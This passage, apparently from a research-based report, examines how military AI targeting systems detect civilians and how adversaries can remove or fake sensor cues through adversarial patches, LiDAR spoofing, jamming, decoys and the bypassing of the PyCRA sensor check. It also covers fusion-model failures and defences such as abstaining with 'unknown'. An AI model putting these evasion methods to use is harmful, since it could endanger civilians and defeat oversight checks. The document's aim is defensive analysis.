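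The turtle in Kwik's story has a real counterpart. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle, even when they turned it around. The classifier only had to label a picture, whereas a sentry gun would first have to find the turtle in a busy scene, where it might be small, blurred or partly hidden by a hand. There is no public report of anyone using such an object against a weapon.

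### Is it harder to fake a crowd than to hide one?

Faking civilian presence can fail in more ways than hiding it. A fake crowd in an apartment block would need phones that move about by day and return at night, body heat, lit windows and people at the door. An adversary who wants to hide a real crowd only needs the signals to be missing, provided that the other side treats missing signals as proof that the building is empty.

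To create a false object on a LiDAR sensor, an attacker must time laser pulses precisely enough to form the object's shape. Many newer sensors prevent this by varying their own timing unpredictably. Sato and colleagues explain that some removal attacks do not need such precise timing, so this feature does not stop them.

In the simulations by Zhang, Panse and colleagues, removal also generally succeeded more often than faking. False vehicles fooled the nine detectors in 7 to 54 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 100 per cent for removal. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the results depend on how many points the simulated attacker adds or removes. The false vehicles consisted of at most 1,000 points, and some existing equipment can inject several times as many.

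When a system has several sensors, how an adversary can remove or fake the signals depends on how the software combines the sensors' readings. Suppose a system uses a phone receiver and a thermal camera to decide whether a building is occupied, and an adversary has a 50 per cent chance of fooling each one, independently of the other.

| How the system decides that people are present | Chance of hiding real people | Chance of faking people |
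|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 25% (must fool both) | 75% (must fool at least one) |
| Both sensors must agree | 75% (must fool at least one) | 25% (must fool both) |

Requiring sensors to agree makes signals harder to fake but easier to remove, as happened with the self-driving program that required its camera and LiDAR detections to overlap. A military worried mainly about decoys might require agreement before reporting anything, which is sensible for checking whether a tank is real. If it applied the same rule to civilians, blocking one sensor could remove a family from the estimate.

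A second sensor is a safeguard only if the software gives enough weight to disagreement between the sensors. One of the nine detectors in the ATLAS simulations combined LiDAR with a camera. The simulated attacks altered only the LiDAR data, so the camera images didn't support the false vehicles. The detector still accepted them in up to 37 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 32 per cent for one that used LiDAR alone. When the attack removed a real vehicle from the LiDAR data, the combined detector missed it in at least 68 per cent of cases.

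Sensors also often disagree without any attack. In poor light, a camera may miss a person whom another sensor detects. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how ordinary mirrors can add objects to LiDAR data or remove them, and notes that a false object with no match in the camera image could be mistaken for this kind of harmless mismatch. A self-driving car may then brake unnecessarily. The equivalent for a targeting system would be to treat a doubtful sign of civilians as real. The military could then miss an opportunity to strike, but it would not kill anyone in the building.

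Agreement over time helps only if the system uses earlier data. Several of the detectors in the simulations used a short history of LiDAR scans but relied mostly on the latest one. In one that used four scans, an attack on the newest scan alone raised the share of missed vehicles from zero to about 47 per cent. Once all four scans were affected, it missed about 90 per cent. When a clean scan arrived, the figure dropped to 15 per cent, although the other three were still corrupted. Relying on the newest scan let this detector recover quickly, but it also meant that the earlier scans would have done little to reveal that a vehicle had suddenly vanished.

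Zhang, Panse and colleagues found that detectors with better scores in normal traffic tended to cope better with removal but accept more false vehicles, so they were not safer overall. They blame a common training method in which developers copy recorded objects into other scenes to provide more examples, which teaches the model to accept pasted objects. This explanation is plausible, but nine detectors are a small sample, and their designs differ in other ways.

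An adversary could also exploit a system that learns from recent data. The Forge article suggests creating a false pattern of life over a long period, so that the system comes to treat unusual activity as normal. It also raises the possibility of keeping activity just below the alert threshold. Either approach would require detailed knowledge of the system, and the article doesn't test either one.

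### What an attacker needs to know

High success rates in research do not mean that an army could use these methods. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, examined how practical such attacks would be in war. It used a hypothetical scenario in which a military searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications, while the enemy tries to hide it.

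The researchers first measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a simple model to classify small pictures of everyday objects, which it did correctly 73 per cent of the time. Then they altered the pictures digitally, using different amounts of information about the model.

| What the attacker knows | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything about the model | 8% |
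| Its training data and design, but not its learned settings | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy helped surprisingly little, since even the least informed attacker cut accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for the best informed. But even the least informed attacker could change every pixel of every picture, which would normally require access to the military's computers. The RAND team left such access out of the rest of the study, noting that an enemy who had it could do more destructive things.

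The patches worked much less well in a physical test. The researchers had designed them with full knowledge of the three detectors, and digital versions had cut detection almost to zero. For the physical test, they attached printed patches to a Jeep or laid them along its route through a remote area, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. The printed patches disrupted detection only below roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not make out the pattern from higher up. A patch might have to be as large as a football field to work from much greater distances.

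The researchers add that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle for long. If it worked in 99 per cent of video frames, at 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that each frame is an independent chance of detection. But successive frames are almost identical, so a patch that works in one is likely to work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

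A radar simulation gave a similar result. Reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's score from 57 to 32 per cent on a combined measure of how well it found and identified the vehicles. Retraining the detector on such examples brought its score back to 56 per cent. The reflectors would also show up as bright spots, which a human analyst might notice. But retraining is possible only after someone has noticed the problem, and successful concealment is hard to notice.

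The audio tests provide the best evidence that simple methods work. Software that identified speakers from recordings was right 82 per cent of the time. A sophisticated attack, which adds noise that listeners cannot hear, reduced this to 70 per cent. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent, and a slight loss of recording quality to 32 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. But that attack also failed when the researchers sent the audio over a radio link, and it required far more knowledge than the simple methods.

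Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Their experiments are several years old, and the clothing and LiDAR attacks described above have since become more effective. But the new clothing still loses much of its effect within 9 metres, so it does not overturn their finding about airborne cameras. The LiDAR attacks work at longer range but need specialised equipment aimed precisely at the sensor.

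Concealment is even easier when the cue is a phone. An adversary who wants a house to look empty can switch off the phones, which defeats any system that relies on them. Moving everyone to the basement may defeat a thermal camera as well. Neither step requires knowing which model the enemy uses, what data it was trained on or how it combines its sensors.

The RAND researchers did not test decoys, so their study does not show how practical it would be to fake a crowd. They note that a large number of false detections could overwhelm the people who check them and force those people to ignore the system. They also see a drawback for the attacker, since the other side can use every decoy it discovers to train its software.

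## Do recognition models notice when an input is missing or false?

Switching off phones hides the people in a building only if the other side's software treats the lack of phone signals as normal. Experiments suggest that it often would. When researchers blank out one of a recognition model's inputs, the model usually still produces an answer, often a wrong one. Models perform better when their designers mark which inputs are missing or train them on incomplete data. The experiments cover tasks such as identifying vehicles in radar images, detecting pedestrians, predicting traffic and controlling robots. They show how such models fail but do not give an error rate for a military system that looks for civilians.

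### Recognising the field instead of the tank

A neural network learns whatever separates the categories in its training examples, even a feature unrelated to the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this shortcut learning. If wolves always appear on snow in the training photographs and huskies never do, a network can tell them apart by detecting snow. It will then score well on similar photographs but mistake a wolf on grass for a husky.

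Researchers have known for about twenty years that software can identify the military vehicles in a dataset called MSTAR from the ground around them. US military research agencies released MSTAR, which contains radar images of ten types of vehicle, in the late 1990s. It is still the main test for software that recognises targets in synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR that named 99.1 per cent of the test vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and retrained the network on the frames. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

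The ground therefore reveals the correct answer, but a network might not use it when the vehicle is also visible. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, examined eight networks trained on whole images. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and ground, hid these regions in every combination, and averaged how much each region raised the score for the correct answer (its Shapley value). The ground accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the total increase, and in four of the eight networks it contributed more than the vehicle.

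The likely reason is that each type of vehicle seems to have stood on similar ground in the training and test images. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the plants affect the radar echo. The contrast between vehicle and ground also differed between vehicle types in the same way in both sets. When Li and colleagues evened out the contrast, the networks relied less on the ground, though the larger ones still used its texture.

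The shortcut stops working when the ground changes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on its images of sandstone and bare-soil scenes, then tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network received | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
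| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, so the background had been misleading the network. But accuracy still fell by 64 points even with the background removed, so most of the loss may have another cause. The background could account for more than 8 points, because the "vehicle only" images still contained some of it. They kept a square around each vehicle, and a typical vehicle filled only about a third of the square.

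Shaya also tested a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images. It correctly identified 79.2 per cent of the missing MSTAR vehicles from the ground alone, more than the first network did, but only 16.8 per cent of vehicles in the new scenes.

Software that estimates civilian presence could develop a similar shortcut. If its examples of occupied buildings came mostly from intact streets and its examples of empty ones from ruins, it might learn to recognise ruins and so classify a damaged block as empty while families sheltered in it. This is an argument by analogy, since both studies tested the naming of vehicles. War changes the look of a town quickly, and a test on images from before the bombing would not reveal the problem.

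### What happens when a sensor goes blank

A fusion model combines data from several sensors. In a common design, each sensor has its own branch of the network, which turns the raw data into a list of numbers, and the final layers combine the lists into one answer. These layers need a list from every branch, so if a sensor fails, engineers often replace its data with zeros. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) describes software of this kind that diagnoses faults in truck engines. If a truck has no sensor data, the software fills the sensor branch with zeros and makes a diagnosis from its other inputs.

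Zero can be a real reading as well as a placeholder for a missing one. For example, an image can be entirely black, or a phone count can be zero. *Fault-tolerant shallow recurrent decoders for sparse sensing with missing sensor measurements* (2026) describes a simple remedy in which the model receives a second input, with a 1 for every real reading and a 0 for every missing one. The model can then learn to discount the placeholders. Without the second input, it may treat them as real data.

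Pedestrian detection provides the closest evidence to the military problem, because the task is to find people. In *Hybrid Attention for Robust RGB-T Pedestrian Detection in Real-World Conditions*, Rathinam, Pauly and colleagues (2024) used street scenes recorded together by a colour camera and a thermal camera. To simulate a failed thermal camera, they replaced its image with a black one. The table gives the share of pedestrians that each detector missed, averaged over settings that allow from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

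| Detector | Night, both cameras | Night, thermal image black | Day, thermal image black |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDS-RCNN | 12.9% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| AR-CNN | 8.4% | 97.9% | 67.5% |
| MBNet | 7.9% | 100% | 71.9% |
| SSD, trained on colour images only | n/a | 53.9% | 25.4% |
| HA-MLPD, told which area is blank | 3.8% | 30.8% | 15.9% |

Colour cameras capture little in the dark, which explains part of the loss at night but not the daytime results. By day, the detector trained only on colour images missed a quarter of the pedestrians. The first three detectors, which received the same colour images plus a black image in place of the thermal one, missed more than two thirds, although most of those people were visible in the colour images. The detectors differ in other ways, so the comparison is not exact, but a gap this large suggests that the black image disrupted the first three detectors' use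 of the colour images.

The last detector in the table, designed by Rathinam and colleagues, did much better, but it needs a mask that marks the blank area and does not detect the failure by itself. Its designers also blacked out some of the images during training. They warn that a wrong mask could mislead the detector.

Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance*, tried to do without such a mask. They added a component that estimates the quality of each camera's image, area by area, and weights it accordingly. This component could in principle detect a failed camera, but adding it to a standard detector raised the miss rate at night without thermal data from 90 to 93 per cent. Training the standard detector on artificially washed-out images, without the new component, cut the rate to 57 per cent. The full design, which used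 both and added a second network to keep the answers consistent, cut it to 45 per cent. The washed-out images seem to account for most of the improvement.

These pedestrians were near a car, and the researchers simulated the failures. A drone's cameras film people from above and from much farther away, and a military contractor may have trained its software to handle lost sensors, so the miss rates don't apply to military drones. The drones' software might still have the same weakness, because any model that learns from complete data can come to depend on its most useful sensor.

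Blank inputs also cause errors in models that work with counts, which are more like phone data. In *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that predict road traffic from sensors in the road. They set the readings from a random 10 per cent of the sensors to zero, as some real failures do, and did not retrain the models. On one road network, the most accurate model became the worst of the four as its error rose about fourfold, while the errors of the other three roughly doubled. On a second network, the leading model's error rose about two and a half times. Results from only four models are weak evidence that more accurate models are generally more fragile, but they show that the model that performs best on complete data may not be the best choice when sensors fail.

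### Random loss and chosen loss

The usual way to prepare a model for missing inputs is modality dropout (a modality is a type of input, such as sound or thermal images). During training, the software randomly replaces some inputs with zeros, so the model must learn to work with the rest. The truck-engine system, for example, drops each type of input with a probability of 20 per cent at every training step but always keeps at least one.

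This prepares a model for the average loss, while an adversary would choose the worst one. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (Liao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) provides the numbers to compare the two. The models label every part of a simulated street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, using four sensors: a colour camera, a depth camera, LiDAR and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The score measures how well the labelled areas overlap with the correct ones, and 100 is perfect. The researchers set the input from one or more sensors to zero and ran the trained models again. The averages below are derived from their results.

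| Sensors available | CMNeXt | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 66.3 | 66.1 |
| No LiDAR | 66.3 | 66.1 |
| No event camera | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| No colour camera | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| No depth camera | 22.9 | 42.8 |
| Average after losing one at random | 51.6 | 58.4 |
| Worst after losing one by choice | 22.9 | 42.8 |

If one of the four sensors is lost at random, a model's expected score is the average of its four scores with one sensor missing. An adversary who knows the model can force the lowest of those scores, which for CMNeXt is less than half the average. The range is wider when two sensors are lost. CMNeXt's score does not fall without LiDAR and the event camera, but it drops to 3.2 without the colour and depth cameras.

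The two models perform almost equally well with all four sensors, so an army that compared only those scores would have no reason to prefer MAGIC. It would also overestimate how much protection four sensors give, because both models barely use two of them.

Random dropout does not necessarily remove this dependence. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) tracked how much a robot's control software relied on vision, language instructions and the robot's own position, as shares that add up to 1. With random dropout, the share for vision was back at 0.95 by the end of training. When training instead removed whichever input the software was relying on most, vision ended at 0.37 and the other two inputs had similar shares.

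Researchers have studied the deliberate removal of inputs for two decades. In 2006 Globerson and Roweis designed classifiers for an attacker who can set to zero the inputs whose loss does the most harm, as *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) recounts. The 2020 paper deals with people who withhold facts about themselves to get a better decision, while other facts are missing for innocent reasons. *Admissable* (2026) applies a similar idea to software that learns by trial and error. It regularly measures which missing input does the most damage, then removes that input more often in training. Its experiments remove only one input at a time, whereas a power cut can remove the signals from phones, routers and lights together.

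*Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) found that, on hospital data, several sophisticated methods for handling missing inputs did not consistently beat a simple one.

Dropout has a less obvious flaw when the gaps carry information. If a computer removes phone readings at random during training, the model learns that a missing reading is unrelated to whether anybody is at home. In a war, families may switch off their phones because they are at home and afraid. The model would then be wrong to ignore the missing readings, however many random gaps it had trained on. No training method can help much when the lost sensor was the only one that could detect the people. Even Tian and colleagues' best detector missed nearly half the pedestrians at night without thermal data. In such cases the safest output is a warning that the evidence is too weak, but dropout alone doesn't enable a model to produce one.

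### Would the confidence score give a warning?

A model that makes errors could still be useful if it reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. This depends on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model reports match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 90 per cent of the buildings it rates as 90 per cent likely to be empty will be empty. To check calibration, testers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a group's average confidence is 95 per cent but only 70 per cent of its answers are correct, the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points in that group.

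A model that is well calibrated under one set of conditions can be badly calibrated under another. In the earlier example, a silent building had a 7 per cent chance of being occupied in normal times and a 56 per cent chance once frightened residents had switched off their phones. Software that reports 7 per cent is perfectly calibrated in the first situation and dangerously wrong in the second. If the reading is its only input, the software cannot adjust its estimate, because the reading is zero both times.

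In Shaya's study, gaps in the training data led a network to mislabel vehicles. The network was trained on 30 types of vehicle from two viewing angles and on ten other types from only one. When tested on the ten types from the other angle, 45 degrees away, it was right 9 per cent of the time. It labelled 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the 30 types it had been trained on from that angle. A network trained without any vehicles from that angle did better on the ten types, at 22.4 per cent. Shaya suspects that the first network had learned to treat the viewing angle as a clue to the type.

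Shaya describes such errors as "confident" identifications but reports no confidence scores. The network also had to choose one of 40 names, so it could not answer "unknown". The pedestrian and driving studies also measure errors but not confidence. Together, the studies are good evidence that models give wrong answers when inputs are missing, but they do not show how often a model's confidence score would have revealed the error.

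Software that searches images for people attaches a confidence score to each person it finds, but normally gives no score to a place where it finds nobody. An operator looking at an empty screen therefore can't tell whether the software had strong evidence that nobody was there or could barely detect people. Lowering the threshold for reporting a person would not necessarily help, because MBNet's miss rate of 100 per cent at night already includes settings loose enough to allow one false alarm per image.

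Overall accuracy can also hide the failure. In *Senti-iFusion* (2025), a study of software that judges people's feelings, one model labelled most samples "weakly negative" when 90 per cent of the inputs were missing, yet its accuracy remained deceptively high. Similarly, if 90 per cent of a town's buildings are empty, software that labels every building empty is 90 per cent accurate but misses every resident.

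#### Checking whether the input looks unusual

An out-of-distribution detector separately checks whether an input resembles the model's training data, so the system can reject an unfamiliar input instead of answering. In *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) describe a method called ODIN, which uses the model's own confidence to make this check. They also report that an adversary could alter an unfamiliar input until it passed such checks.

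A missing signal may go unnoticed without any alteration to the data, because silence is common in ordinary data. In the traffic sensor data, some zeros look normal and others do not. The last column, derived from Hamad and colleagues' figures for the first road network, shows how many standard deviations zero is from the average. A standard deviation is a measure of how much readings normally vary.

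| Measurement | Average | Lowest value in the data | Distance of zero below the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in five minutes | 209 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Share of time a vehicle was over the sensor | 5.2% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Speed | 63 mph | 3 mph | 7.7 |

A detector that looked only at vehicle counts could not distinguish a false zero from a real one, since a road can be empty at night. But working sensors in the data never report an average speed of zero. The failed sensors reported zero for both count and speed, so even a crude check on speed could have caught them. The forecasting models had no such check and used the false zeros.

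A phone count is like the vehicle count, because a receiver detects no phones in most empty buildings. The black thermal image is like the impossible speed, since a real street is never uniformly black, and a simple test would probably have caught it. But if everybody is in the basement, the thermal camera produces a normal image of a wall. A check on the sensor data alone would accept both the phone count of zero and the image of the wall, although a check that covered a whole street might flag the lack of phone signals.

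The frightened town and the nearly deserted town described earlier gave the same share of signals, so one reading per building is not enough to tell them apart. *Zero Inflation as a Missing Data Problem* (Phung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general nobody can separate real zeros from false ones using the recorded data alone, even if the failures are completely random. Its main example is bloodstream infections among patients treated outside hospital, whose records often show "no infection" when the information is missing.

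Their proof also suggests that analysts can work out how many of the zeros are false if they have a separate sign of whether the recording worked and know how reliable that sign is. A larger model trained on the same data could not do this, because the data do not contain the necessary information.

### What about language models?

Armed forces are starting to put language models on top of these systems, so commanders may receive the sensors' output as a paragraph of text. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media and lets users ask questions in plain English. The paper adds that companies advertise language models for writing briefings and reports. A sentence such as "no civilian activity detected" is true whether the sensors worked and found nobody or were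 switched off.

A language model has an advantage over the classifiers in the experiments above because it does not have to choose from a fixed list of names, so it can report that phone data for a district are missing. But if the fusion software passes on "0 phones" instead of "no data", the model does not receive that information, and Phung and colleagues' proof applies to it as much as to any other model. A model that can also look up news of a power cut or a phone company's outage notice might still flag the zero as suspect.

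The available experiments provide little evidence on whether language models do this in practice. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together, then removed the images and compared these models with others trained on text alone. In 26 of 27 combinations of model design and dataset, the model that lost its images did worse than the one trained on text alone, much as the pedestrian detectors did. On a 100-point accuracy measure, the models trained on both inputs scored about 5 points lower on average without the images than with them, and 20 points lower in the worst case.

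Three of the 27 combinations used BLIP-2, a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. The researchers had attached a classifier to it, so it could only choose a category and could not report that the picture was missing. BLIP-2 dates from 2023, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. The experiment shows that a model of this type can come to depend on its images, but it does not test whether a current language model, asked to write a targeting brief, would report a missing sensor or fill the gap with a plausible guess.

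### Benchmarks without civilians

Public benchmarks for missing inputs include the driving benchmark from Liao and colleagues and *MuteBench* (2026), which compares six fusion designs on nine datasets from medicine and wearable devices. In *MuteBench*, the family of models that divides the work among specialised sub-networks lost the most accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons. On seven of the nine datasets, losing a whole type of input did more harm than losing parts of the data within each type.

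None of these benchmarks tests how well a model estimates whether civilians are present after someone has removed the cues. The pedestrian tests come closest, but everyone in them is on the street in view of a camera. A test for buildings would need records of who was inside each one when the sensors detected nothing. Armies rarely collect such records, even after a strike.

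## How can a system detect that its signals have been tampered with?

Because a recorded zero can mean either that a sensor found nothing or that it failed, most defences against tampering check for separate evidence that the sensor was working. Each defence misses some of the ways a cue can be lost, so the system also needs a safe default for cases that no check can resolve.

In a fictional district about a kilometre across, with 3,000 residents, a military receiver is picking up 400 phones at nine in the evening and none a minute later. The residents may have left. They may also still be there, with their phones undetected because a power failure has shut down the phone masts or somebody is jamming the phone frequencies.

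| Evidence | Evacuation | Power failure | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from the phone masts | Normal | Gone | Drowned in noise |
| Radio noise on phone frequencies | Normal | Normal or low | High |
| Battery-powered test transmitter | Received | Received | Not received |
| Street lights | On | Off | On |
| Phones in neighbouring districts | More than before | No increase | No increase |
| People on a thermal camera | Crowds leaving, then nobody | As before | As before |

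Real cases are messier. Masts often have backup batteries, and an army that jams phones may have cut the power too.

### Is the channel working?

The simplest check is whether the receiver can detect a transmitter that should be in the area. Phone masts broadcast all the time, so a receiver that picks up the masts but no phones is probably working. If it picks up neither, the lack of phone signals doesn't show whether residents are present. Troops can also leave a small transmitter in the area to test the receiver, and analysts can check phone companies' outage notices to see whether the masts are down.

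In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of a blocked channel meant a 19 per cent chance that a silent building was occupied. Suppose the receiver picks up a test transmitter 95 per cent of the time when the channel works and never when it is blocked. If the receiver picks up the test signal, the chance that the building is occupied falls to 7 per cent. If it doesn't, there is a 69 per cent chance that the channel is blocked, and the chance that the building is occupied rises to 52 per cent.

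In the silent district, the receiver still picks up the test transmitter and the noise level is normal, but it detects no signal from the phone masts. This makes jamming unlikely and suggests that the power has failed or the government has switched off the network. In either case, the system can no longer use phone signals to tell who is there.

The check takes few resources, but it tests only the radio path and the network. It will not detect when residents have switched off their phones, as the frightened residents of the town described earlier did.

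### Do other sensors agree?

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. For example, if a car's satellite navigation shows it moving faster than its odometer does, one of the two is faulty or under attack. A thermal camera can similarly provide a check on phone signals used to detect civilians.

Sensors often disagree without any tampering, though, so the system has to distinguish normal disagreements from suspicious ones. At the rates used in the earlier examples, where the camera detects people in only half of the occupied buildings, the camera and the phone receiver disagree on 32 per cent of all buildings. In almost all of these cases, the receiver picks up a signal and the camera detects nobody, which is normal when people are indoors. The camera detects people while the receiver picks up no signal in only 1.5 per cent of all buildings, but this rises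 to 30 per cent if the phone channel is blocked.

A drone over the silent district finds people in 12 of 40 buildings. If phones were working, we would expect fewer than one of the 40 to have people but no signal, so the finding is strong evidence against the theory that the district was evacuated.

This check uses aircraft that a commander may want elsewhere. It fails if everyone is in the basement, or if an adversary has fooled both sensors. Cheap off-the-shelf equipment can control the readings of several environmental sensors at once. The comparison is also worthless if the software resolves every disagreement by discarding one sensor's reading, as the self-driving program did when it discarded its camera's detections of pedestrians.

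### Sending a probe and checking the echo

Active sensors such as radar and LiDAR send out energy and measure what comes back, so they can check for tampering by changing what they send and seeing whether the echo changes with it. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues first presented such a system, PyCRA, in 2015 and describe it in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016).

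One detection method is built into a sensor that measures the speed of a car wheel. The sensor produces a magnetic field, and the teeth of a metal ring disturb it as the wheel turns. At random moments, the sensor switches its field off. A genuine signal should then fade in a predictable way, and anything left over must come from another device. To stay hidden, an attacker has to notice the pause and stop transmitting too, but the attacker's coil can't stop instantly.

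Whether PyCRA detects an attack depends on how often the sensor takes readings and how quickly the attacker can stop. At 10,000 readings a second, it could reliably detect attackers who needed 500 to 700 microseconds (millionths of a second) to stop. At 30,000, it could detect those who needed only 100 to 200. Shoukry and colleagues surveyed commercial coils strong enough for such an attack and found that they take much longer than 200 microseconds, so the defence seemed to have a comfortable margin.

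Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) soon found a way around PyCRA. In *Sampling Race*, they tested its check on a medical drop counter and bypassed it completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few crude components. PyCRA relies on the attacker not knowing when the probe will change, but the sensor takes time to register the change. An attacker who reacts within that time can stop transmitting before the sensor detects the attack. Designers can make the sensor sample faster, but an attacker can sample faster too. Shin and colleagues concluded that there was no robust, general defence for active sensors.

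Newer LiDAR sensors use a related idea, varying the timing of their pulses. This protects better against false objects than against the deletion of real ones, but deletion is the greater danger for civilians.

None of this works for a passive sensor, such as a phone receiver or a thermal camera, which sends out no probe to vary and so has no echo to predict. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) describe a deeper limit in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*: the step from a physical quantity to an electrical signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". Encrypting the data afterwards protects only what the sensor has already accepted, including any false signal.

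A military could send out a signal that prompts phones to reply, but a phone that is off will not respond. PyCRA also assumes that the adversary cannot alter the thing being measured. That assumption is reasonable for a wheel inside a car, but false when a militia has ordered someone to switch off their phone or a family has moved out of the camera's view.

### Changes that are too fast to be real

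A system can reject changes in its population estimate that no crowd could produce. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers 83 metres in a minute. If the 3,000 residents are spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 500 metres, and all of them set off for the nearest edge at once, about 70 per cent will still be inside after a minute. The estimate should not fall below about 2,100 in that time, whatever the phone data show. Cars are faster, but 3,000 people would not all get into cars within the same minute.

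Residents who leave must also arrive somewhere, so an evacuation is even less likely if phone counts in neighbouring districts have not risen. Darin and colleagues applied this reasoning to the whole of Gaza.

Such checks need only a clock, a map and some earlier data. But the limit on how fast people can leave is useful only very briefly. At walking pace, the whole district could empty in six minutes, and after that an evacuation could explain the missing signals. Software that keeps only the latest reading would then clear the alarm just because time had passed. It should keep the alarm until other evidence shows where the people went.

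A slow loss of signals is harder to detect. If an adversary silences a district gradually over a night, the number of signals falls much as it would if residents were leaving in an orderly way. An ordinary power cut looks similar, because phone batteries run down at different times over a day or two. The check also gives false alarms, because network maintenance can silence a neighbourhood as quickly as a jammer.

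### Reporting "unknown"

Even after all these checks, the system may be unable to determine whether anybody is there, and what it reports then matters more than any of the checks. It can abstain, which means giving no answer when the evidence is too weak or suspect. A workable rule for civilian presence is to treat a missing signal as "unknown" unless a recent check has shown that the channel was working and that occupied buildings of this kind normally give a signal. Under the same rule, the civilian harm estimate assumes that civilians are present whenever the result is "unknown".

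Suppose a street has 100 buildings, 60 of them occupied, and the channel is blocked, so the system detects no signals from any of them. Treating them all as empty would be wrong for 60 buildings, and treating them all as occupied would be wrong for 40. The consequences differ more than the counts, because the first kind of mistake can kill a family, while the second leads to a delay, a smaller weapon or a cancelled strike.

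A system that marks a place as occupied must still estimate how many people are there. For the silent district, it should go back to 3,000, the last figure there was good reason to believe. For a single house, the number of prewar residents can be far too low, as it was for the Malaka family's house. Where displaced people are sheltering, the estimate should allow for a full house rather than an average number of occupants.

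US policy already contains a rule of this type for weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a system that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander set to end the attack or get further input from its operator (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The rule would help civilians only if those limits included a working check for their presence.

Abstention can fail because the "unknown" label gets lost between programs, for instance when a blank field in one database becomes a zero in the next. It can also fail because the label appears so often that people learn to click past it. Commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and an alert on every building in a city without electricity would probably be bypassed too. An out-of-distribution detector can trigger an abstention when an input looks strange, but it may not trigger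 one when signals are missing, because that input usually looks ordinary.

### Can an enemy exploit the caution?

A commander could object that this rule restricts the forces that follow it and rewards the other side for tampering. If the system must assume civilians are present when it detects no signals, an enemy can protect an ammunition store by jamming the phones around it. If the system must count every sign of life, an enemy can do the same with a few decoy phones.

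The objection about jamming is weaker than it looks, because a commander whose phone count is jammed still has the information that an army without phone data would have. He can send a drone, ask an informant or wait, and he can attack if the target is important enough to justify the harm he must now assume the attack would cause. He has lost only a quick way of declaring buildings empty. A jammer's transmissions can also reveal its position.

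The opposite rule also leaves an incentive to tamper. If a system treats missing phone signals as a sign that no civilians are present, an enemy who wants to provoke an atrocity can arrange one by switching off phones. US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described a similar danger in a letter to the defence secretary. He warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, because an incident could cause the United States to lose access to bases abroad.

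Decoys are a more serious problem than jamming because they add false evidence, while jamming only removes evidence. A good decoy can protect a real military target for as long as it takes to check. An army facing many decoys would need sensors that a decoy phone cannot fool, and it might not have enough. The rule also does not suit air defence, where crews may not have time to wait. For buildings, the delay seems justified, particularly since power cuts take far more phones off the network in a war than any known deception has.

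### Removing the cues before deployment

Testers can find out in advance how a system behaves when cues disappear. They take recordings of places they know were occupied, delete one kind of cue at a time, and count how often the system reports "empty". They then delete several kinds together, because one power cut can remove more than one. A system with five kinds of cue has 31 combinations to test, counting each kind alone and all five at once.

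Testers must measure how often the system reports an occupied building as empty, not just its overall accuracy. Showing that this rate is low takes a fairly large sample. If a system makes no such error in 300 occupied buildings, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, provided that the buildings resemble those it will encounter in war. Testers can use the same recordings for every combination.

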